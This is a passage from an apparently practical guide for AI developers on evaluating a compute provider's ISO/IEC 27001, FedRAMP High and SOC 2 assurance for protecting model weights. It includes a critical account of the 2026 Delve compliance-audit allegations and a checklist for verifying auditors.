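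### How much an auditor has time to see

ISO/IEC 27006-1 bases the length of an audit mainly on headcount, with adjustments for factors such as complexity. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gave the certifiers it accredits until July 31, 2025 to adopt the current edition, according to its *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024). The certifier generally counts everyone who works under the organization's control, wherever they are, according to European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, for multisite (C.6)*. Freelancers count too, according to *New Requirements of ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* by the security consultancy usd. A landlord's guards probably don't count towards the provider's audit, because they answer to the landlord.

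When many people do identical work, the certifier can count as few as the square root of their number. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, determination of initial number of persons* gives an example in which 49 technicians count as 7. This is sensible for most companies but suits AI data centers poorly. If the hall in the invented deal has 30 technicians with the same job, they could count as 6, even though they work beside a file that cost $1 billion. A certifier can add audit time for the higher risk, and the developer should ask whether it did.

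An initial audit of a company with a few hundred staff typically takes around 15 auditor-days. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, or about 77 minutes for each of the 93 reference controls if the auditors did nothing else, but they also examine the risk assessment, interview managers and write the report. A surveillance audit usually takes about a third as long, so auditors look at only some of the controls each year.

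Auditors may do some of their work remotely. The American standards body ANSI notes that the 2024 edition removed a rule under which certifiers needed their accreditation body's approval to do more than 30% of the planned on-site work remotely. Certifiers must now report how much they used remote methods and how well those methods worked. They can also visit only a sample of an organization's sites. An address on the certificate is therefore weak evidence that an auditor has recently visited that building.

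An auditor can notice in about an hour that nobody has reviewed the badge list since spring, but ISO/IEC 27001, like SOC 2, doesn't require tests against a capable thief. Schellman states on the Equinix certificate that such audits "are not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity".

### Related standards

Providers often list other standards beside ISO/IEC 27001. Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27017:2015 Certificate* page describes ISO/IEC 27017 as a supplement with cloud-specific guidance. It covers, for example, separating customers who share machines and removing a customer's files when the contract ends, both of which matter to anyone renting a cluster. A certifier may add it to the main certificate, as in Alcumus ISOQAR's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the Polish company CloudFerro, or issue a separate one, as Bureau Veritas did for IBM. Either way, the scope needs the same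 checks. EY CertifyPoint (2024), for instance, limited Google's ISO/IEC 27017 certificate to enterprise customers and a list of named products.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI. Crusoe (2026) says its certificate covers the AI services it sells and the AI it uses internally, with attention to safety, bias and accountability. That scope has little bearing on a developer's own weights on a bare-metal machine. Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a specific requirement for protecting weights that a host holds for someone else.

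The AI Controls Matrix, from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, deals with weights more directly. It has 18 domains of controls, with guidance for different roles in the AI supply chain, according to the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The companion *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that a developer signs its weights, tracks their versions and validates them before deployment. Signing reveals tampering but does not prevent copying. The guidelines also tell auditors to confirm that outside audits cover training and deployment infrastructure, which would include the rented hall.

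Those two documents address the company that develops the model. The matrix is voluntary, so a developer that wants its compute provider to follow particular controls should put them in the contract.

### Checking a certificate

The developer should check the certifier first, because certificates are easy to fake and some allegedly have been. Accreditation bodies publish what each certifier may certify. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman includes ISO/IEC 27001. The developer should look up the accredited entity, which may differ from the office that did the work. IBM's certificate lists the certifier's local office in Houston, but the accredited entity is a branch in London.

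The certifier can then confirm that the certificate is still valid. In BSI's directory, the entry for FTI Technology shows the certificate number, scope, standard, start date and expiry date. Other certifiers offer an online checker or answer enquiries. Checking with the certifier also exposes outdated copies, such as an older Equinix certificate from Schellman that is still on the website of the Swiss company METANET. It refers to a Statement of Applicability from October 2024, a year older than the one on the later certificate.

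Next, the developer should compare the supplier's full legal name, the product and the hall's address, down to the floor or suite, on the certificate with those on the order form. If any of them differs, the developer should ask the certifier what it examined and get the answer in writing.

The next document to check is the Statement of Applicability. Providers commonly treat it as confidential, although Salesforce lists its own beside its certificates. The developer should check that the statement's version matches the one on the certificate and test each exclusion against the ways someone could steal the weights. The reasons in this table are invented but plausible for a provider of rented machines.

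| Reference control | Possible reason for excluding it | What the developer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| 5.22, monitoring of suppliers | No supplier handles customer data | Does "supplier" include the landlord and the contractors who swap parts? |
| 7.2, physical entry | The landlord runs the doors | Who approves the landlord's badge list, and how often does the provider check it? |
| 7.10, storage media | Customers encrypt their own files | Where do failed drives go, and who counts them? |
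| 7.13, equipment maintenance | The manufacturer services the servers | Who accompanies the manufacturer's technician? |
| 8.12, data leakage prevention | Bare-metal customers control their own traffic | Would anyone notice a terabyte leaving through the management network? |

### A certificate that leaves out the hall

Suppose the provider in the invented deal sends a valid certificate from an accredited certifier, and the legal name on it matches the order form. The scope is "development and operation of the cloud software platform", and the only site listed is the provider's head office. But the developer is renting bare-metal machines in a leased hall 500 kilometres away.

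The provider's Statement of Applicability includes all 93 controls, but they apply only within the certificate's scope. The physical entry control that the auditor saw was the door to the head office, and the storage media were probably office laptops and backup drives. The developer therefore can't learn anything about the hall from the statement, even if they find no fault in it.

The certificate does have some value, because engineers at the head office may operate the management network. If the provider confirms that this network is in scope, the developer has evidence that someone has looked at how those engineers get and lose access.

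The landlord may have its own certificate. Certi-Trust's scope for Portus, for instance, covers power, cooling, security and connectivity at the site. A similar certificate for the hall would cover the landlord's doors and guards, but not the technicians who remove failed drives from the machines, because they work for the provider. The provider's certificate would not cover them either, because it excludes the building where they work. The same gap can occur between two SOC 2 reports when one carves out the landlord.

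The developer should therefore ask the provider to extend the certificate's scope to the bare-metal service and the hall. The certifier would have to set aside time for this, since IAF (2024), the international association of accreditation bodies, lists audit time for scope extensions among the new requirements in ISO/IEC 27006-1. If the provider waits for a surveillance audit on November 1, the developer will have had its weights in the hall for two months and paid $100 million in rent before the certifier examines the site. A special audit before September 1 would avoid this. The provider may object that it doesn't own the building, but BSI's list for Scaleway includes six rented halls.

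## What a FedRAMP High authorization covers

A provider may also tell the developer that it has "FedRAMP High". The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services that US federal agencies want to use. High is its top level and usually takes a provider far more work than an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. But "High" doesn't describe how strong an attacker the service can resist, and the authorization may cover different machines from the ones a private customer rents.

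### What "High" measures

Federal agencies rate their systems by how much harm would follow if the information leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. Limited harm makes a system Low, serious harm makes it Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm makes it High. Sussman (2016), in *FedRAMP High Baseline Requirements Published*, described the first set of High requirements as meant for systems rated High on all three counts. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a 2026 proposal, gives loss of life as an example of the possible harm.

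The rating doesn't specify an attacker, so it can't be converted into one of RAND's security levels. A system that dispatches ambulances could be rated High even if no foreign state is interested in it. State hackers can also breach authorized services. In 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud and stole emails from the commerce secretary and other senior officials, according to the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica. FedRAMP had authorized that service at Moderate, so the breach isn't direct evidence about High.

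Agencies apply the ratings to their own systems. The model weights in the invented deal have no rating, because they don't belong to an agency, and no official has considered how much their theft would harm the developer.

In 2026, FedRAMP renamed the "FedRAMP authorization" a "FedRAMP Certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people believed that an authorization meant the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a service. FedRAMP also replaced the impact levels with classes. Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Older contracts and advertisements use the older terms.

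Class A is an entry level. Under FedRAMP's rules (FedRAMP, 2026), a provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months and answers to a shorter set of FedRAMP requirements. A separate assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised firm is optional. A provider that advertises itself as "FedRAMP Certified" without giving the class may therefore be offering little more than the SOC 2 report the developer has already read.

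### The High baseline

FedRAMP takes its requirements from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The set of controls for each level is called a baseline. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* gives 410 controls for High, 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low under the catalogue's fifth revision, or "Rev5". The current Class D list has 409. FedRAMP dropped the control that required providers to keep a plan for fixing known weaknesses.

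The FedRAMP High total of 409 controls includes "enhancements", which are additions to a basic control. Account management alone makes up 11 of the 409. The list is still more demanding than ISO/IEC 27001's Annex A, because a provider must address at least every control on it, whereas an organization can exclude an Annex A control if it gives a reason.

Several controls required at High but not at Moderate are directly relevant to the theft of model weights. SC-7(10) requires a provider to prevent data from being taken out of the system and to test whether those protections work. Others require tamper protection, tracking and verifying the wiping of storage media, and comparing computer logs with records of who entered the building. The comparison might catch a technician who logs in at a rack without having badged into the hall. SOC 2 and ISO certification don't require controls this specific.

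The authorization has gaps, however. SP 800-53 includes an enhancement that requires two people to approve a sensitive action, but FedRAMP left it out of Class D. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard, written as a set of additions to SP 800-53, does require dual authorization for critical operations on protected models. The Class D list requires protecting data in storage and in transit, but not encrypting the accelerator memory that holds the weights while a model runs.

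SP 800-53 leaves blanks in many controls, such as how often a provider must test for leaks. FedRAMP used to fill in many of them. For example, it limited each privileged user to three simultaneous sessions, according to its proposal to revise the baselines. In 2026, FedRAMP removed most of these values and told providers to set their own. One Class D provider might now test for leaks every month and another once a year, so the developer should ask for the values as well as the list of controls.

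FedRAMP also stopped assuming that all customer data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption. Providers now document where they use such encryption, and the customer decides whether that is enough. A developer should check that the provider uses it everywhere the developer would store model weights.

### From boundary to monitoring

A provider first draws the authorization boundary around the machines, software and outside services that handle federal data or affect its security. FedRAMP now calls this the Minimum Assessment Scope. Under the older process, the provider then wrote a system security plan describing how it met each control inside the boundary. The 2026 rules replace the plan with a "Security Decision Record" because FedRAMP reasons that agencies need to know what the provider decided and did more than what it intended.

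The provider then hires and pays an independent assessor to test the controls. For Class D, the assessor must have finished within three months of the application. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, the assessor can limit the new review to what has changed since. This is stricter than SOC 2 practice, where a provider might cover an eight-month gap with a letter from its own managers.

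The assessor and the provider also record the system's known weaknesses. For years, providers listed open weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with a date for fixing each. FedRAMP has replaced that document with a list of Accepted Weaknesses, explaining that providers mostly used the plans to live with weaknesses for long periods. A private buyer should try hard to get this list, because an agency might reasonably accept a weakness that exposes a few hundred routine records, while a developer with a single file worth $1 billion on the same kind of machine might not.

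Next, an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorization to operate. Class D providers still need this step. FedRAMP has opened routes that don't need an agency sponsor, but only for the lower classes. A compute provider that sells only to private AI companies therefore can't currently get FedRAMP High, however good its security is, so not having it shouldn't count heavily against the provider.

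After authorization, the provider has to keep supplying evidence. The traditional rules required scans and an updated list of weaknesses at least monthly, plus scans by the assessor at least yearly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new rules require quarterly reports and formal notice of significant changes. They also cut the deadline for reporting some incidents to 15 minutes.

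### The review of Microsoft's government cloud

ProPublica reported in March 2026 on how this process worked for Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft evaluated it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted and decrypted as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email, but they never got the detail they wanted for email either.

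By October 2023, FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and the interim director ended it. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a new team, which finished reviewing only two of GCC High's many services and wrote that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because several agencies already relied on it. FedRAMP attached conditions to the authorization and, in a cover report, described the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

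A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted to FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos stands by its assessment and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. Coalfire declined to answer written questions. The GSA said that having vendors pay their own assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet their professional obligations.

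Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, that it never received the second team's criticism, and that it has met the conditions. Its main representative in the talks blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams, but conceded that "there was always something missing". So the two sides agree that the reviewers didn't get what they asked for, but disagree about whether the request was reasonable. The outline of events is hard to dismiss because ProPublica had internal memos and meeting minutes as well as interviews, although several of its sources were anonymous.

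This example covers only one product, which is office software rather than rented accelerators. ProPublica also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs, that agency reviews were sometimes poor. FedRAMP still authorized many of the packages from those reviews, even though details were missing.

The most useful information in this case was in the cover report and in private conversations. A private buyer, such as an AI developer, can't speak privately with a provider's assessor, but it can ask for the cover report and any conditions, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

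The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House had asked for more, including rigorous reviews and checks on providers' encryption. If FedRAMP works as the GSA now describes it, a company can't rely on a listing as proof that a service is secure.

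### The 20x reform

In March 2025, the GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a new version of the authorization process that replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence. A provider reports on a set of Key Security Indicators, such as whether it restricts network traffic and logs changes. At Class C, it must have at least two automated checks for each indicator and supply at least six months of results. The published rules for Class D require four automated checks and 18 months of results. A new service can start without past results if the provider has the checks running and agrees to accumulate them over time.

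Automated checks improve on sampling for some controls. A program can compare every active account with the staff list each night, while an auditor might look at 25 accounts once a year. Automation helps much less in a data hall, because software can report that a door was locked but not what a technician carried out. The provider also chooses the checks. After the second pilot, FedRAMP reported that assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be.

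The programme has made these changes with fewer resources. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) put its budget at $11 million, down from $22 million, and ProPublica found roughly two dozen employees left. GSA (2025) announced 114 authorizations for the fiscal year by July, more than double the previous year's total. Only four services had come through the 20x pilot by then, so automation can't explain most of the increase. People who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the programme now has stronger oversight.

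FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in the summer of 2026, as it announced in *Propelling Change* (2026), but only for Classes A to C. FedRAMP's change log (2026) records the first full Class C certification on November 2. The Class D trial, limited to ten participants, has slipped to January 2027, according to *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026), a page from the compliance firm Lazarus Alliance.

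Any provider's High listing in late 2026 therefore comes from the Rev5 process. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027, and promises to keep existing certifications active only until the end of 2028. The five-year contract in the invented deal would outlast that date, so if it requires "FedRAMP High", it should also state what will replace that requirement.

The reform does not yet cover companies like the provider in the invented deal. FedRAMP designed the first three phases for services that run on another company's authorized cloud and postponed "the rare services that operate their own physical infrastructure". Its proposed definition of a self-hosted service includes services whose providers keep their own hardware in a colocation landlord's building. FedRAMP plans to admit such services under its 2027 rules and hopes to reuse the certifications that data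 center operators already hold. If it reuses them, the FedRAMP package a developer reviews could rely on the landlord's existing SOC 2 report or ISO certificate instead of a new inspection of the data hall.

### Whether it reaches the cluster

Even if the provider in the invented deal had a federal customer and a FedRAMP High authorization, the developer would still have to find out whether the authorization covered the machines it was renting. It might not, for several reasons.

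Many providers have built a separate version of their cloud for the government. The government region may have its own buildings, networks and staff rules, and a private developer would normally rent in the commercial region. Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) notes that two of the five goals of 20x address this split. The split is likely to last longest at High, because FedRAMP expects Class D to need considerable spending on government-specific requirements and expects few commercial services to make the full investment.

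Even in the right region, the authorization covers only certain services. FedRAMP's public Marketplace has recently begun to show a description and an availability date for each certified service. It also lists the outside resources within the assessed scope and shows which have their own FedRAMP certification. A developer can check in a few minutes whether a provider's listing includes bare metal.

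If the listing covers only virtual machines, it is weak evidence about bare metal, just as a SOC 2 report on a managed platform would be. Even if the listing includes bare metal, the developer runs the operating system, so it is partly or wholly responsible for many of the 409 controls, including those on user accounts and software updates. The provider's assessor won't have tested the developer's work on those controls.

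Like a SOC 2 report, a FedRAMP High assessment may not cover new buildings. If the assessor finished in February, the assessment doesn't include a hall that opened in April. The provider may have since notified its government customers that it was adding the site, but that doesn't mean anyone has assessed it.

The developer should ask the provider to confirm in writing that both the bare-metal service and the hall's street address are inside the current Minimum Assessment Scope, and then ask for the pages of the assessor's report that cover the hall. FedRAMP packages exist for federal agencies, so a private customer will usually need the provider's agreement to see them. A provider may reply that it runs its commercial halls the same way as its authorized ones. That may well be true, and useful if so, but the developer would be relying on the provider's word.

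### Impact Levels 5 and 6

The Defense Department has its own scale for cloud services, which builds on FedRAMP. Providers mention its upper two levels to suggest military-grade protection.

| | Impact Level 5 | Impact Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sensitive but unclassified, including unclassified national security systems | Classified, up to Secret |
| Other customers | Physically separate from customers outside the federal government | Only customers authorized for classified work |
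| Network | The department's unclassified network | The department's Secret network |
| Provider's staff with access | US persons who have passed background checks | US citizens with security clearances |

Thiergart and colleagues list FedRAMP High among the reference frameworks for Level 6, along with CNSSI 1253, a government instruction on choosing controls for national security systems. They plan to map Level 6 to their draft SL5 requirements in a later version. They consider most controls from existing high-security baselines necessary for SL5 but not sufficient.

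Like FedRAMP's classes, these levels depend on the information, and the department assigns them only to its own information, so a private developer's weights have no impact level. Separation from other customers and staff vetting would help protect weights, but they apply only inside the authorized environment. A provider with a Level 5 region has shown that it can run a segregated site, so the developer could ask what the same measures would cost in its own hall.

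### FedRAMP High in export rules

For a few months, FedRAMP High seemed likely to affect data centers that had no American government customers. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. A data center operator that wanted standing approval to receive chips, instead of a license for each shipment, had to meet security conditions that included the FedRAMP High standard.

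The government was worried that foreign states might steal weights or divert chips. FedRAMP High would have given it a long list of controls that assessors already knew how to test, which is a sensible reason to choose it. But the list was not designed to stop a state-level attacker, so a data center could have met the condition and still been vulnerable to one.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and wouldn't enforce it. A developer therefore has no duty under that rule to keep its weights in a FedRAMP High facility. Export policy has kept changing since, and an individual licence can carry its own security conditions. Before copying weights to a foreign data center, a developer should have an export lawyer check the current rules and the operator's chip licences.

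## Judging the auditor and the compliance software

SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and FedRAMP assessments all depend on an assessor whom the provider pays. Many providers also buy software that collects the evidence and connects them with an auditor. A buyer therefore has to judge the auditor and how the audit was done, as well as what the document covers.

### How compliance software works

Vanta, Drata and Secureframe sell compliance automation platforms. A customer gives the platform read access to its cloud accounts, staff directory, code repository and similar systems. The platform then runs scheduled checks on their settings, such as whether storage is encrypted and whether every administrator uses two-factor login, and saves each result as dated evidence. It also supplies template policies and maps each control to several standards. For example, a quarterly review of user accounts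 can count towards both SOC 2's criterion CC6.3 and ISO/IEC 27001's reference control 5.18.

Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, describes its process in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It collects a customer's information, gives auditors a dashboard of evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or pick one from Delve's network.

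Automation works well for checking settings, as with FedRAMP's 20x checks. A compute provider's compliance platform could flag an engineer's login to the management network if it still works on the day he leaves.

The software tests only the systems the company connects. If the provider in the invented deal connects its office accounts but not the data hall's management network, its dashboard can show every check passing even though the software has no data from the hall. For controls that depend on what people do in the hall, somebody uploads a document or a screenshot, and somebody else has to judge whether it is genuine.

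Mapping has a drawback for the buyer too. When a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate rely on the same uploaded evidence, they are closer to one piece of assurance than two.

The most serious risk is to the auditor's independence. Professional standards require auditors to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. But a compliance platform may already have suggested the controls, drafted the system description, gathered the evidence and recommended the audit firm, so a hurried auditor may accept the platform's work without testing it independently.

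### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous former customer of Delve accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions itself and having audit firms sign them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver worked with people at other Delve customers. Their main evidence was a spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports and had become publicly accessible by late December 2025.

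The 575 leaked files consisted of 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of which were Type II. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 reports for distinctive sentences and found an awkward line about endpoint security software in 493 of them and an ungrammatical line about security policies in 492. These counts are strong evidence that the reports share a template, which isn't misconduct. They don't measure how similar the full reports are.

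The evidence about the auditors' conclusions is more damaging. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had added its company description, network diagram or signature. Spreadsheet rows with test entries such as "sdf" had matching reports containing the same letters, which suggests that a program generated the reports. One draft had the audit firm Accorian's cover but the licence number of a different firm, Accorp.

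According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports also stated that four controls could not be tested because the relevant events never happened. The reports stated that no customer had had a security incident, significantly changed key roles or lost a customer of its own during the period covered, which was typically three months. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report.

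Suppose the 259 reports cover separate companies, and each company had a 99% chance of getting through the period without an incident. The chance that all of them did is 0.99^259, or about 7%, which is low but not absurd. If each had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that none lost a customer is about 1 in 700 billion. The real odds depend on how many customers these companies had, and some of the leaked files appear to be tests or duplicates. Even so, it is hard to believe that auditors checked separately for lost customers for each of the 259 reports.

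The leaked files were drafts, so the auditors might have rewritten them before issuing the final reports. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for a company called Ziina and found no difference except Accorp's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of Cluely and every other company in the spreadsheet, but gives only Ziina and Cluely as examples. Anyone with the leaked files and a customer's final report could repeat the comparison.

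DeepDelver is anonymous and not a neutral witness. DeepDelver says their own company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place and kept quiet about false answers it had given on a customer's security questionnaire.

### Delve's reply and what others confirmed

Delve denied the allegations on March 20. It said that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent auditors do the testing, and that it uses templates that auditors provide. Delve argued that overlap is normal because most platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls. It also said the ready-made board minutes were only starting points for customers to edit.

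This reasonably explains identical lists of controls, and perhaps identical test procedures, but not identical findings about what happened at 259 companies. Delve also says the draft comes before the auditors' tests. A draft at that stage can properly contain the company's description and controls, but not test results, because there are none yet.

On April 3, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, published a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He still rejected the accusations, blaming them on an attacker who he said had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data.

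Both sides agree that the leaked spreadsheet came from Delve, since Kaushik called it "our audit tracking spreadsheet", but they disagree about how it got out. DeepDelver reproduces an earlier email in which Kaushik blamed human error for making the document public. Even if someone stole the spreadsheet, that wouldn't explain why the drafts contained conclusions.

Delve also lost the backing of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had helped launch it. Hills, in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described the split as just "parting ways".

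Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate. But DeepDelver reports that the leaked spreadsheet was called "Ongoing Accorp audits", which is hard to reconcile with that denial.

A buyer can receive a report that contains real audit tests but an unreliable description of the company. In a statement that bsykes quotes in *The Delve Scandal*, Lovable, an AI software company that Delve had promoted as a customer, said it had moved to Vanta in late 2025 and that Prescient Assurance had audited it independently. DeepDelver obtained Prescient's report and agreed that the tests looked specific to Lovable. But the report's description of the company still contained Delve's standard text, including security measures that Prescient had not tested.

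None of these events is a finding by a court, a regulator or the accounting profession, and none of those bodies appears to have published one by December 2026. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü claimed in *ABD, 22 yaşındaki Selin'i konuşuyor! Türkiye'nin gururu olmuştu, soruşturma başlatıldı* that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation. The claim deserves little weight because the article gave no source and also reported a fall in the value of Delve's shares, although Delve is a private company.

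The leaked documents make it likely that Delve's system put auditors' conclusions into draft reports before any testing. It is much less certain how often auditors then did genuine work. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

### AI suppliers among the customers

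Several companies in the case supply AI software or infrastructure. LiteLLM makes a gateway that developers use to send requests to different AI models. Digital Today, relaying a TechCrunch report of March 30, says LiteLLM had used Delve for two security certifications. Shortly after credential-stealing malware hit its open-source version, LiteLLM announced it was leaving Delve and would get recertified through another company.

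Context.ai, which makes AI office software, was apparently another Delve customer. Blasting News' *Violazione dati Vercel* (2026) identifies Delve as its certification partner, though this is a weak source. Attackers broke into Context's systems in March 2026 and probably stole tokens that gave its software access to users' Google accounts. They used one to take over the work account of an employee at Vercel, a hosting company, and then reached some of Vercel's systems and customers' credentials. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel told affected customers to change their credentials, notified law enforcement and hired investigators.

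There is no evidence that a stricter audit would have prevented either attack. Vercel might not have read Context's report anyway, because Context says Vercel wasn't its customer. A Vercel employee had used the tool, so Vercel's purchasing staff may never have had a reason to ask for the report.

Duos Edge, which runs small data centers, is the closest to a landlord or compute provider. Its report was the only one of the 494 to replace Delve's standard description with a detailed one of its own. According to DeepDelver, the controls and the auditor's conclusions still matched those in the other reports. DeepDelver also says that Duos Edge's managers asserted that the examination covered all five SOC 2 categories, while the table of tests covered only Security. If so, a customer could have spotted the mismatch in minutes by comparing the assertion with the table.

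### Who supervises the auditors

In the United States, only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report. State boards of accountancy issue the licences and can suspend or revoke them. The AICPA can discipline or expel its members, but it can't take away a licence.

Firms that do this work generally also go through peer review every three years. Another accounting firm examines their quality procedures and reviews a selection of their engagements, then gives a grade of pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. If the firm under review issues SOC 2 reports, the selection must include at least one SOC engagement.

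Peer review helps, but it has limits. The firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer. A new firm's first review may not be due for 18 months, and the firm could sign hundreds of reports before then. If a firm does careless work on a tenth of its SOC 2 engagements and the reviewer reads two, the reviewer has a 19% chance of seeing a careless one. A reviewer who reads only one report also can't notice that its results are identical to those in 200 others.

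Accreditation bodies supervise accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers by inspecting their offices and watching some of their auditors at work. A company can also sell certificates without accreditation, but nobody supervises it in this way, so a buyer should give its certificates little more weight than the provider's own claims about its security.

### Who pays

A provider that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to an easier one, which puts pressure on auditors to be lenient. A platform that refers customers to an auditor adds to that pressure. Suppose a platform sends an audit firm 200 clients a year, each paying $5,000. Losing one client over a qualified opinion would cost the firm $5,000, but a reputation for being difficult could cost it all the platform's referrals, worth $1 million a year. DeepDelver claims that over 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used either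 Accorp or Gradient, a certifier that DeepDelver believes is part of the same operation.

An audit's price can also indicate how much work to expect. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test. A director of Gradient allegedly offered both audits for less than $2,000. DeepDelver kept the messages about that offer private, so outsiders can't check it. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would pay for 20 hours of work across both audits. An initial ISO audit of a company with a few hundred staff takes about 120 hours.

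Delve says that customers can use any auditor and that only licensed auditors issue opinions. Accountants add that misconduct would put their licence and reputation at risk for one small fee. They also point out that investors rely on audits of financial accounts even though the audited companies pay for them. But audits of American listed companies have stronger safeguards. A committee of directors hires the auditor, and a federal watchdog, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditor's work. SOC 2 reports have neither safeguard.

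Buyers are part of the problem too. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and just ticked a box. If customers don't read reports, a provider has little reason to pay for a thorough one. *The Delve Scandal*, published on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' articles, says nobody can tell how common such practices are, but they are probably not the norm. A developer spending $600 million a year can reduce the risk by asking to approve the choice of auditor before the examination starts.

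### A one-day check

The developer in the invented deal can learn a lot about the auditor in about eight hours of work if it schedules the calls and requests in advance.

The developer should spend the first hour checking the audit firm's licence. It can take the firm's name, and usually its city, from the signature page and look the firm up on the state board's website or on CPAverify, a free database that covers most states. It should also check that any licence number in the report belongs to the firm that signed it, a check that would have exposed the Accorian draft. If the licence is invalid, the developer should stop there. A valid licence is only weak evidence of good work, so the developer should then ask the firm for its latest peer review report. If the firm is too new to have one, the developer should rely more heavily on the other checks.

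The developer should spend the next two hours comparing the report with other suppliers' reports. It probably has some on file, and some of those may come from the same auditor. It should check that its confidentiality agreements allow the comparison, and keep the text on its own machines. Similar controls and test procedures are normal, but identical results, spelling mistakes or explanations of why a control could not be tested are a reason to question the auditor. The report's description of the infrastructure should also fit the provider's business. If a bare-metal provider's report describes virtual servers in another company's cloud, the description probably came from a template for software start-ups.

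The developer should then take an hour to compare the exceptions in the provider's last three reports. Three years without exceptions don't prove that the audits were weak. If the provider has 80 controls and each has a 1% chance of an exception in a given year, the chance of three clean years is 9%. At 3% per control, it falls below 1 in 1,000. A stronger warning sign is a result that can't be right, such as a provider with thousands of staff reporting that nobody left during the year.

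Another hour is for a call with the partner who signed the report. The auditor owes the provider confidentiality, so the provider has to give permission first. The developer should ask:

- Who visited the data hall, and on what dates?
- Who chose the samples, and where did the full lists come from?
- Which evidence came only through the compliance platform?
- Who wrote the first draft of the test results?
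- What share of the firm's SOC 2 clients came from that platform?

An auditor may decline to discuss the firm's business. One who can't remember whether anybody visited the hall is a bigger concern.

The remaining three hours go to checking original records for three controls that matter to the model weights. The developer should pick the dates and items, because the provider could choose its best ones. The provider can hide other customers' details and show the records on a shared screen. If the hall is too new to have records, those from a similar hall run by the same staff will do.

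| Control | What to request | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the data hall | The door log for one week, and the approvals for five people in it | Each approval is older than the person's first entry and names an employer |
| Disposal of failed drives | The serial numbers of all drives removed in one month | Each number appears on a destruction record or on a drive still in locked storage |
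| Access to the management network | A live list of administrator accounts | Each account belongs to a current employee or a named contractor |

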